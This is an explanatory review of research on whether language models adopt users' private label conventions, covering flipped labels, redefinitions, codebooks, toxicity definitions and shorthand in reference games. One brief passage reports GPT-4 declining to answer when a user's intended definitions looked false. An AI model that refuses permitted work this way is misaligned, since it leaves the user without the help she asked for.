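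Across 14 datasets, GPT-J's average accuracy with exchanged labels was 37.4% when it ran all its layers and 47.7% when it stopped after the sixteenth. With correct labels, the full model scored 65.5%, so stopping early recovered a little over a third of the difference. The researchers also found attention heads in late layers that copied the exchanged labels from examples of the same class. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and exchanged labels by an average of 38.9%, with little effect on accuracy when the labels were correct.

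Halawi and colleagues were studying harmful imitation, so they called the exchanged labels false and described the later layers as "overthinking". For a user with a private convention, the later layers produce the labels she wants. If the owner has flipped her tags, the prediction at a middle layer may be "urgent" for the double charge, and later layers then change it to "routine".

To apply her flipped tags, the model has to detect that a message is pressing, so information about the usual answer should be present even when the model follows her convention perfectly. Its presence doesn't mean the model secretly disagrees with her. The early-stopping result also shows that the usual label word can be ahead of hers partway through the computation. When Halawi and colleagues used "A" and "B" as labels for film reviews, stopping early gave accuracy no better than chance. The two-step account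 can explain this, since the model may have classified the review by that point but not yet retrieved the letter to use.

More recent measurements suggest that the labels' usual meanings remain active until the model answers. Gao and Gao repeated their comparison of ordinary and flipped labels on Qwen3 models of different sizes. The last column is the push from the examples minus the push from the words' usual meanings, which is positive when the model favours the flipped label.

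| Model | Push from the examples (nats) | Push from usual meanings (nats) | Net push towards the flipped label (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.55 |

The largest model followed flipped labels best, with average odds of nearly 3 to 1. The words' usual meanings influenced it more than they influenced the smaller models, but the influence of the examples grew faster with model size. Instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5 and left them nearly balanced. If other models work the same way, the examples outweigh the prior in each answer without erasing it, so a few ambiguous examples or a slip by the user could make the model revert to the usual meanings.

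Mistakes in a user's examples can mislead a model even when the labels have no usual meaning. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether four models with up to 8 billion weights could infer an arithmetic operation or a made-up vocabulary from examples. Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and accuracy still dropped when seven correct examples surrounded the corrupted one. In the arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's new errors followed the rule in the corrupted example. Both the correct rule and the corrupted one were detectable in the early and middle layers, but the model settled on an answer only in the late layers.

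### The models and labels behind these findings

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 34 billion weights or fewer. Tao and colleagues included one with 70 billion, and Sun and colleagues repeated some of their analysis on two models of about that size. Outside researchers cannot inspect the hidden states of the leading closed models. The experiments also measured immediate answers, and none traced how a model uses a rule it has first written out.

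Nearly all the labels were single tokens, which makes it easy to define a label's vector and to check one position for the answer. A tag such as "call back before lunch" takes several tokens, which the model has to produce one after another. Gao and Gao restrict their account to short sentences, two classes and at most twelve examples.

Attention heads may not be essential. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that Mamba2, a language model that carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, also learned flipped labels from examples. Its accuracy improved with more examples, much as the transformers' did.

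## Stating a convention in words instead of showing it

Instead of teaching her tags by example, the shop owner could write, "When I tag a message 'routine', it needs an answer today, and when I tag it 'urgent', it can wait." That sentence states the whole rule, whereas a set of examples leaves the model to infer it. It should also be stronger evidence than a few odd tags, which could be mistakes. Kossen and colleagues found that such statements helped only while there were few examples, but they tested early models, and developers have since put much more work into training models to follow instructions.

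### When larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning tasks, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and asks a simple question about it. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model must choose between "4", which follows the new definition, and "3", which ignores it. The task has 1,244 items, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

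In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest all beat guessing, but in more than half of the families the largest did no better than guessing, or worse. These models included Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, the two largest in the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

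This seems to contradict the experiments with flipped examples, in which the largest PaLM model followed the user's labels more readily than the smaller ones. But those prompts contained 32 examples, while a Redefine item has a single sentence, and little in a base model's training would lead it to treat that sentence as binding. Small models may also have done well on Redefine without understanding the definition, since a model that simply favours a digit it has just read will answer "4".

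Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, found a more complete failure in computer code. In the programming language Python, "len" measures the length of something and "print" displays it. A programmer can swap the two names with the line "len, print = print, len", which amounts to an exact statement of a flipped label. The researchers collected 1,000 functions from public code and put a swap of this kind before each one. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version.

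Every model tested this way preferred the wrong version every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred it more strongly. Chat models, which were shown both versions and had to pick the correct one, did only slightly better. Anthropic's Claude models of the time were right in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. The wrong version was always code that a programmer had published. It may therefore have appeared in some models' training data, which would have made it more probable regardless of the swap.

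### The same test in 2026

Wu and Xiao gave the 1,244 Redefine items to three recent models and found large differences between them. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinitions, the two OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had a prior to override. The items have been public since 2023, and some could have been in the models' training data.

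A correct answer can also hide a remaining pull from the old meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this pull with prompts that define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The definition favours "forest" and the usual meaning favours "hospital". Wang compared the two with the score

*S* = ln *P*(forest) − ln *P*(hospital),

and then replaced "doctor" with a word that has no strong associations, such as "class", in both the definition and the question. The drop in *S* caused by using "doctor" is the interference from its usual meaning.

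For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion weights, *S* was 16.8 nats with "class" and 8.0 nats with "doctor". The usual meaning of "doctor" reduced the model's preference for the new meaning by more than half, measured in nats. An accuracy test would not have detected this, because the model still favoured "forest" over "hospital" by about 3,000 to 1.

All 11 models in the study, which had between 1 and 9 billion weights, showed interference on average. It ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 nats, enough to divide the odds of the new meaning by 4 to 15. Words with stronger associations generally produced more interference. Opposites, such as "small" defined as "big", produced the least, and they are the closest equivalent to flipped labels. However, Wang's prompts asked for a synonym when testing opposites and for a related word otherwise, which may explain some of the difference.

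After Wang allowed for size and other factors, instruction-tuned models showed less interference than base models. Instruction tuning had made PaLM stick more to the usual meanings when it was given flipped examples. The two results are compatible if instruction tuning teaches a model to take meanings more from a user's statements than from the user's examples.

### How to word a definition and where to put it

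In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models Mandarin sentences to translate into English, each with a stated new meaning for one familiar noun. For example, the Mandarin word for "programmer" might now mean "apple". They used 150 nouns, in sentences that suited either the old meaning or the new one.

The models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations and the old one in 19%. The new meaning was more common when the sentence suited it (86%) than when the sentence suited the old meaning (64%). In a second experiment, both meanings fitted the sentence, and the models still used the new one 80% of the time, so they were not adopting it just to make sense of an odd sentence. They adopted new meanings slightly less often for frequent words than for rare ones. In all four model families tested, the larger of the two models adopted the new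 meaning more often, the reverse of the 2023 result on Redefine.

The way the prompt introduced the definition also mattered.

| Introduction to the new meaning | Translations using it |
|---|---|
| An instruction to use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84% |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82% |
| A rule of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% |
| A rule of a language game | 72% |
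| An instruction to ignore any new rule | 60% |

Seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time even when instructed to ignore it, so a high rate of adoption doesn't show that a model is following instructions. When GPT-5.5 could reason before answering, its use of the new meaning under the "ignore" instruction fell from 29% to zero, while it stayed above 99% under the other four instructions. With reasoning, two Qwen models instead used the new meaning almost every time, regardless of the instruction.

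Replacing "means" with the more tentative "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%. Repeating the definition several times in the same place did not help, but stating it once before the task and again after the sentence raised the rate to 87%. The shop owner could try putting her rule at the top of the prompt and again after the new message. Her task is harder, though, because a translator can copy "apple" straight from the definition, while a model that tags messages must first decide which ones are pressing.

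### When later text disagrees with the definition

A user who has stated a convention may not keep to it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested how much one sentence after a stated redefinition can change how the model completes the next sentence. The test used 870 ordered word pairs, made from 30 words, and a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompt stated a redefinition, continued with a sentence that used one of the two words, and ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

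Their example pair is "mouse" and "letter". The unfinished sentence might describe a cat chasing something tiny and grey, so the natural word is "mouse". Averaged over all the pairs, the natural word had a probability of 18% without a redefinition, and the other word had almost none. After a statement that "letter" means mouse, the natural word fell to 2% and the other rose to 59%. The effect of the extra sentence then depended on how it related to the stated rule.

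| Relation | Stated rule | Later sentence | Effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reversed |
| Competing | "letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reversed |
| Compatible | "mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakened |

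Letters don't eat crumbs, so the first sentence suggests that "letter" stands in for "mouse". This agrees with the rule in the reinforcing case and contradicts it in the next case. In the competing case, the later sentence uses the animal's ordinary name, although the rule has just given it another. In the compatible case, the sentence shows only that "mouse" can still mean the animal, not whether it can also mean a letter. The model keeps following the rule, but less strongly.

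A simpler explanation, that the model prefers whichever word it has just read, fits only three of the four cases. In the compatible case, "mouse" became less probable after the model had read it. The later sentences also had very little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that repetition may still play some part. A mismatch also complicates the findings, because the rule told the model how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word it would write.

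After explaining that "routine" means pressing, the shop owner could easily add that "the urgent ones are piling up", using "urgent" in its usual sense. The experiment suggests that one competing remark like this could undo her explanation, at least in a mid-sized model that answers without reasoning.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow definitions that conflict with the names of the labels. It used three codebooks, the lists of categories and definitions that social scientists use to sort texts, and moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". On reports of protests, Mistral-7B chose the label that fitted the new definitions 11% of the time and the original label 56% of the time. The figures were 13% and 21% with a codebook for political violence, and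 3% and 30% with one for party manifestos. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, tested on fewer texts, followed the new definitions at most a quarter of the time.

The researchers then added labelled examples to the prompts. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral's average score for following the new definitions was about 0.02 on all three codebooks. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. In a related test, they gave the examples new labels and added the original definitions. This raised the score for the original labels by less than 0.05.

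These models followed definitions far less often than the models in the translation study, possibly in part because a codebook changes many labels at once and the ordinary name for each definition is still on the list. A model that recognises a rally makes a mistake if it simply writes "rally". In the translation study, the prompt redefined one word and supplied its replacement.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) found similar resistance in GPT-4. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with a score of 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Swapping the definitions of the labels lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.83 to 0.74, whereas a model that followed the swapped definitions would have scored around zero or below. When the researchers supplied plainly false definitions, GPT-4 declined to answer, which is sensible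 if the definitions are a mistake but would frustrate a user who intended them.

### Moving the boundary of a familiar label

These experiments all keep the same categories and change only their names. Moving the boundary between categories also requires the model to judge some cases differently. Toxicity is a useful test because organisations define it differently. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez give the example of the message "you are awful at this". It may count as toxic in an online game, where it insults another player, but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group.

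In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online messages, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. They first gave the models only the name of the category. They then added the collection's definition, a few labelled examples or both, and used software to improve the prompts. Across these conditions, the additions corrected 34.8% of the models' initial errors.

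Definitions also introduced new errors. With the definition alone, average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%, but the models changed 11.3% of their answers. Since there were only two possible labels, this means the definition corrected about 65 answers per 1,000 messages and made about 48 correct answers wrong.

Larger models were not reliably easier to correct. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights corrected 44% of its errors, while a Qwen model with 72 billion corrected 28%. The models' reported confidence better predicted whether the additions would correct an error. The additions corrected about half of the wrong answers given with 60 to 70% confidence, but only about a fifth of those given with more than 90%.

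Some of the other 65% of errors may have been faithful readings of the definition. The researchers marked answers against labels that people had given, and those people may not have applied the written definition consistently. A definition borrowed from a different collection gave slightly higher average accuracy (82.6%) than the collections' own definitions, which is one sign of this inconsistency.

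The models also changed their labels in response to the borrowed definitions. Narrow definitions of hate speech lowered the share of messages labelled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, and a broad definition from gaming raised it by 13. Yet the models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91% with every definition, compared with 87% without one. Their confidence reflected how sure they were under the definition in the prompt, and did not indicate that the definition was wrong for the task. If the shop owner pasted in an outdated version of her rule, a model could apply it just as confidently as the current one.

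Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to define toxicity and measured how closely its answer matched each collection's definition. Models with closer definitions tended to classify that collection more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the collections. The shop owner could do a simple version of this check by asking a model what it would count as "urgent" before she tells it her rule. The further its answer is from hers, the more carefully she should check its tags.

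Commercial contracts often narrow the meaning of an ordinary word, which makes them a useful test of shifted boundaries. Wu and Xiao asked a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, 1,500 questions about contract terms, deliberately over-representing difficult ones. Without the definitions, the model got 320 wrong. Adding the contract's own definition corrected 163 of these errors but made 83 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%.

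It is hard to tell how many of the 157 remaining errors were the model's fault. Some definitions referred to parts of the contract the model hadn't received. Other models had written the questions and the answer key. One researcher reviewed 27 questions, chosen mostly because checking models had disagreed about them, and found that 14 were faulty or lacked support in the source. On a separate, smaller set of 671 contract questions, which the researchers tied more closely to the definitions, supplying the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. A narrowed meaning is evidently not always hard to apply, but the results on the larger set show that supplying the definition doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

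### When the model never sees the definition

A term's definition may be missing from the model's input because the user gave it in an earlier conversation, or because a tool passed along only part of a long document. Wu and Xiao tested software that picks out the passages of a contract most relevant to a question. Those passages included the necessary definition only 29 to 44% of the time.

GPT-6-astra followed nearly every redefinition included in its prompt. When the definition was missing, it got 36.5% of questions about made-up workplace vocabularies wrong if the term was a common word with a new meaning, 12.7% if it was an invented word and 4.2% if it was a word in its usual sense. These mistakes are not failures to follow instructions, because the prompt contained none. In practice, it matters more whether a model gives any sign that it might be missing information.

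Asking a model the same question again does not reliably catch a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash initially got 229 of 761 questions wrong. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question, all ten repeated the original mistake in 93 of those 229 cases. Taking the most common of the ten answers corrected 38% of the original errors, and a slightly smaller share when the term was a redefined common word.

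DeepSeek's stated confidence was even less useful for redefined common words. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, its confidence was lower for the wrong one only 46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Consulting a second model would have caught few of these errors either, since DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong.

Wu and Xiao also asked DeepSeek to write its own definition of each term, using only a description of the workplace. This raised accuracy only from 70% to 71%, because the definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong. Giving the model the true definitions raised accuracy to 97%. The missing information had to come from the source, which for a private convention is usually the user. The tests did not let models ask what a term meant, as a careful human assistant might.

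Confidence became more informative once a model had a definition. Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its confidence, was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones 64% of the time without a definition and 82% of the time with one. Confidence can therefore help to find cases where a model has misapplied a rule, but it helps much less when the prompt contains no rule or, as in the toxicity study, the wrong one.

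### Renaming a category and redrawing it

GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on Redefine and the weak results on toxicity come from different models as well as different tasks. The toxicity study used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and the codebook study used open models of a similar age or older. None of these studies tested GPT-6-astra on the toxicity definitions or the rearranged codebooks. A current model might do much better on both, especially if it could reason before answering.

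The tasks probably matter too. The two-step account of Tao and colleagues suggested that a new boundary is harder to adopt than a new name, and a written definition may not settle every case. If the shop owner reserves "urgent" for pressing messages about money, the model still has to decide whether a customer's threat to cancel an order unless she replies today counts as being about money.

The strongest models have nearly solved clean renaming when the user states it in the prompt. Researchers have not shown the same for redrawn boundaries, and a model can follow an unstated convention only if examples or other context reveal it. Someone with an unusual boundary should therefore state the rule and show a few cases near the boundary, such as the shop owner's projector message, labelled by that rule.

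## Forming shared shorthand with one partner

People who work together often settle on private names through conversation, without anyone stating a rule. The shop owner might first tell her human assistant about "the customer who wants to return the brass lamp because the base is cracked". By the end of the week, both call him "the lamp man". This name is a private labelling convention that refers to one person instead of a class of messages.

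To share such a name with her, a language model would need to understand it when she uses it, use it in its own messages, and associate it with her, since another user's "lamp man" may be someone else. Experiments give good evidence that models can understand a partner's shorthand. Models produce it mainly when instructed or trained to, and there is little evidence that they associate it with a particular partner.

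### How people arrive at a private name

Psychologists have studied private names since the 1960s with the repeated reference game. Two players see the same pictures in different orders. The director describes one, and the matcher tries to pick it out. The players repeat this with the same pictures over multiple rounds. Many researchers use tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, because these have no usual names and the players have to invent some.

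Descriptions shrink quickly, often from a full sentence to a word or two. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman released a large collection of such games with *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019). They found that players mostly drop grammatical words such as "the" and "of" and keep a few nouns and adjectives. Each pair settles on stable descriptions, but different pairs use different names for the same figure.

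Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, describes the same pattern in ordinary talk, where word choice varies a lot between conversations but little within one. She and Herbert Clark explain this as a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between partners to see an object in a certain way, which they show by reusing the same words.

A simpler explanation is that people link a name to an object and expect everyone to use it. Metzing and Brennan tested the two explanations in *When conceptual pacts are broken*. Listeners took longer to find an object when the partner who had agreed on a name with them used a different one. The delay was shorter when a newcomer used the new name, so listeners' expectations depended partly on who was speaking. Psychologists still debate how large this effect is. Speakers also adjust to their partners. In games described in *From partners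 to populations* (2021), speakers went back to longer descriptions when a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds.

### Understanding a partner's shorthand

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, replayed 54 recorded games between people, with a model in the listener's place. Each game used four similar photographs, and the speaker described each one six times. In the standard version, the researchers shuffled the photographs before every turn. GPT-4 picked the right photograph 88.9% of the time in the first round and 91.2% in the last.

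GPT-4's accuracy barely improved over the game, but the descriptions were getting shorter and harder to follow. When it saw each description without the earlier ones, its accuracy fell from 87.5% at the start to 83.8% at the end. Seeing the game's history therefore raised its accuracy by about one point at the start and seven at the end, which suggests that the model used the history to interpret the speaker's shorthand.

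In an easier version, where the photographs appeared once and kept the same letters throughout, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100%, about the same as people. Hua and Artzi point out that a model could do this by matching each new description to earlier text about "image B", without using the photographs. This shortcut might be enough for the shop owner, because understanding "the lamp man" mainly requires finding the message that introduced him.

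Results with harder material are mixed. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models followed recorded games played by other people and did not improve over the rounds, even with the full transcript. It also reviews one in which models improved quickly when the prompt contained earlier descriptions of the same figure.

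### Producing it

Hua and Artzi also put five models in the speaker's place, with GPT-4 as the listener. When the instructions did not mention efficiency, the messages of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude got longer over the game, while two open models repeated their first descriptions. When told to give no more information than the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept changing the words. A listener who has learned "the lamp man" gets little help from it if the next message says "the brass customer", even though that is just as short.

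GPT-4, Gemini and Claude produced something like the human pattern only when specifically instructed to shorten their messages, reuse words from earlier ones and then stick to the shortest version that worked. Hua and Artzi suggest that models have no reason to do this unprompted because, unlike people, they do not find talking effortful.

Later models behaved the same way. *TRACE* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhao and Conwell (2025) with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over six rounds, pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% on a set of tangrams, while pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

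Zeng, Paige and colleagues tested how much the wording of the instruction matters. Pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 models matched pictures of 12 baskets over five rounds. One prompt was to be informative but concise. The other was to make descriptions as short as possible, with only a word or two in later rounds. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710 words per round and shortened their messages only modestly. The second prompt cut their word count by 76%. Their descriptions shrank from about five words per basket to under three, and they reused all their earlier wording by the last round. They still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly.

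GPT-5.5 could therefore produce short, stable names, but it didn't do so when asked only to be concise. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the shop owner would probably do better with "once we have a short name for a customer, keep using it" than with "be concise".

### Training models to shorten

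Characters in television series often mention something at length and later refer to it briefly. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tried to teach a language model to do the same. They used software to find such cases in 2,000 scripts and turned them into about 21,000 pairs of possible continuations, each with a better and a worse option. The better option used the short form for a repeat mention but the long form for a first mention, so that the model would not use shorthand that nobody had explained. They also trained the model to write a special marker before each repeat mention.

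They tested the result on a game without pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and a GPT model guessed which one it was. Each object came up six times.

| Speaker | Characters per message, first round | Characters per message, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), trained | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), trained | 48.4 | 41.6 |

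The untrained models often lengthened their messages and kept adding new words. The trained ones also became more consistent, and their scores on a test of general ability hardly changed. People did much better, with messages of 17.3 characters in the last round, but they evidently don't always form conventions either. That figure excludes the 35.5% of participants whose wording stayed inconsistent, because the researchers thought these participants had misread the instructions.

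In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) used no human examples of shortening. They had two models play the game with each other and sampled four possible descriptions for every target. They ranked the shortest description that led the listener to the right picture above every description that was longer or failed. If the four have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words, and only the four-word one fails, the speaker learns to prefer the seven-word description to the other three.

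This rule compares only descriptions from the same turn, so it never directly rewards a model for saying less than it did before. Descriptions get shorter because the listener comes to understand shorter ones. A four-word description that fails in the first round may succeed in the third, once the listener has seen what earlier descriptions referred to, and it then becomes the preferred one.

The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in this way and had it describe new pictures to people. Over the course of a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last round, people also responded faster to this model than to one trained only to succeed.

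Both parts of the rule were necessary. The model that learned from success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over a game. When a model learned only to be brief, a simulated listener's accuracy on photographs was close to chance. The shop owner needs the same balance, since a name that is too short could refer to two customers.

### People and models together

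*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compares how pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 instances and mixed pairs played the game. The pairs described ten tangrams five times each, swapping roles after every turn. The researchers measured accuracy, description length and word overlap between successive descriptions of the same figure. Word overlap is the number of different words the two descriptions share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined.

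| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout |

The two copies ended with about twice the word overlap of human pairs, but the measure favours pairs that do not shorten their descriptions. If "leaping dancer with raised arm" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is only 2 out of 5, although this is how people form a convention. Repeating the long description word for word scores 5 out of 5. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the copies learned to understand each other, because their accuracy started low.

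Human pairs mostly described the figures with analogies, such as "the ice skater", while only 5% of the descriptions between copies of GPT-5 were purely analogical. The rest were largely about triangles and angles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs then sent messages about as short as those between people, and their accuracy improved slightly, but they still had much lower accuracy and less word overlap than human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 did very well with the new instructions, but the researchers had refined those instructions on games between copies.

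Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need shared "interpretative biases", meaning that they tend to see the same things in a figure and build on each other's descriptions in compatible ways. Their second experiment supports this by ruling out message length as the main cause. However, two copies of GPT-5 presumably share all their biases, and at the start they understood each other little better than mixed pairs did. Any advantage they had must have come from how they used the feedback rather than from seeing the same thing at first.

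Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5 in a basket-matching game. Accuracy with Gemini fell from 83–92% in the first round to 50% in the fourth, while with Claude it started at 25–33% and never rose above 63%. Two copies of GPT-5.2 did better, as expected if copies of a model share biases, but the researchers ran each mixed pairing at most twice.

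In their main experiment, only pairs of people improved. Accuracy between two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% over four rounds. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by about 15 points per round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The decline between the two copies seems to contradict the near-perfect score of the GPT-5 copies on tangrams. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 could not see the pictures from earlier rounds. In the later test of the two prompts, where it could see them, pairs of models stayed accurate. Neither arrangement gave a person and a model a shared shorthand as good as the one two people develop.

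### Keeping a name tied to the right person

Two partners who use the same words may have agreed on them, or they may both be using the words anyone would choose. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations by creating false pairs. They matched one pair's exchange about a tangram with another pair's exchange about the same figure at a similar stage. The speakers in a false pair both knew the figure but had never talked to each other, so words that depend on a shared history should overlap less in false pairs than in real ones.

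Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared with the other speaker were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in false ones. Among copies of GPT-5, 97.9% of turns in real pairs contained shared wording, compared with 98.2% in false pairs. The copies also used about 59 words or word parts per turn, compared with seven for people, and barely shortened their descriptions.

When turns are that long, almost any two descriptions of a figure will have something in common, so the measure could have missed a small effect of the partner. A finer measure showed a slight effect in the middle of the games. The sessions were also short, and each pair of models described a given piece fewer than two times on average. Wang and colleagues therefore found no good evidence that GPT-5 forms partner-specific names, but they did not show that it cannot.

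Private conventions can also include what a speaker leaves out. The shop owner may omit details that she expects others to fill in, while a colleague omits them by mistake. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to treat two such speakers differently. The model builds structures from coloured blocks, following written instructions from "Pragmatic Pia" and "Literal Lisa", who both sometimes omit a colour or a number. When Pia asks for a stack without naming a colour, she always means the colour of the previous stack. The same assumption is right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model receives feedback showing what the speaker wanted.

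The researchers first asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 4. With complete instructions, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were confident with both speakers. With incomplete instructions, their ratings were lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. The difference was larger for people than for any model. GPT-5.1 also made the usual guess 98% of the time for Pia and 79% for Lisa, so it had learned something about which speaker's omissions it could fill in.

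In a second experiment, the models could ask about a missing detail. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took off 5. Since Pia's omissions always follow the usual rule, guessing earns 10 points each time, while asking first nets 5. For Lisa, guessing loses 3.3 points on average, while asking first still nets 5. A model that has learned the difference should therefore put nearly all its questions to Lisa.

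| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adjusted its questioning to the speaker. GPT-5.1, which had shown the clearest difference in confidence, almost never asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every omission, whoever the speaker was. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half the people asked at least one question, although they got no answers. Those people did adjust to the speaker, asking questions on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's. They lost no points for asking, so their rates are not directly comparable with the models'.

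Even the difference in confidence may not show that a model tracks the speakers separately. All of one speaker's instructions came before the other's, so a model that gave more weight to recent feedback would also have become more cautious with Lisa and more trusting with Pia. Gemini still treated Pia's instructions as unreliable when she came second, as if it had learned that instructions in general were unreliable. A stricter test would alternate the two speakers and check whether the model changed its interpretation each time the name changed.

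## Inferring what a user prefers from a few choices

Suppose the shop owner asks a language model for two draft replies to each customer and sends the one she likes better. She is in effect labelling one draft "preferred" and the other "rejected", and another shop owner might label them the other way round. To predict her next choice, the model has to work out from a few earlier choices what kind of reply she prefers, much as it had to work out which messages she tags "plum".

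### Scoring responses for one person

Developers already use choices of this kind to train chat models. They collect many people's choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts how much a person would like it. Those scores then guide the chat model's training.

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of response *y* to request *x*, and σ for the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into a probability. The model's probability that a person prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)). Training adjusts the weights to minimise the pairwise loss, averaged over all the recorded choices:

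loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)).

If a friendly draft scores 3 and a formal one scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose the friendly one 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 when someone chooses the friendly draft and 2.13 when someone chooses the formal one, so surprising choices change the weights most.

This method assumes that everyone has the same taste. If half of all users choose the friendly draft nine times in ten and the other half choose the formal one nine times in ten, a single reward model can do no better than give each draft a probability of 50%. A model given each user's group would be right 90% of the time. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *MiCRo* that when people fall into groups with different preferences, a single reward model of this type has an error that remains however flexible the model is.

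A personalised reward model also conditions its score on information about the user, *z*, so the score becomes *r*(*x*, *y* | *z*). The loss is otherwise the same. The simplest *z* is a list of the user's past choices, placed in the prompt so that the model learns the user's taste in context.

### Reversing a user's past choices

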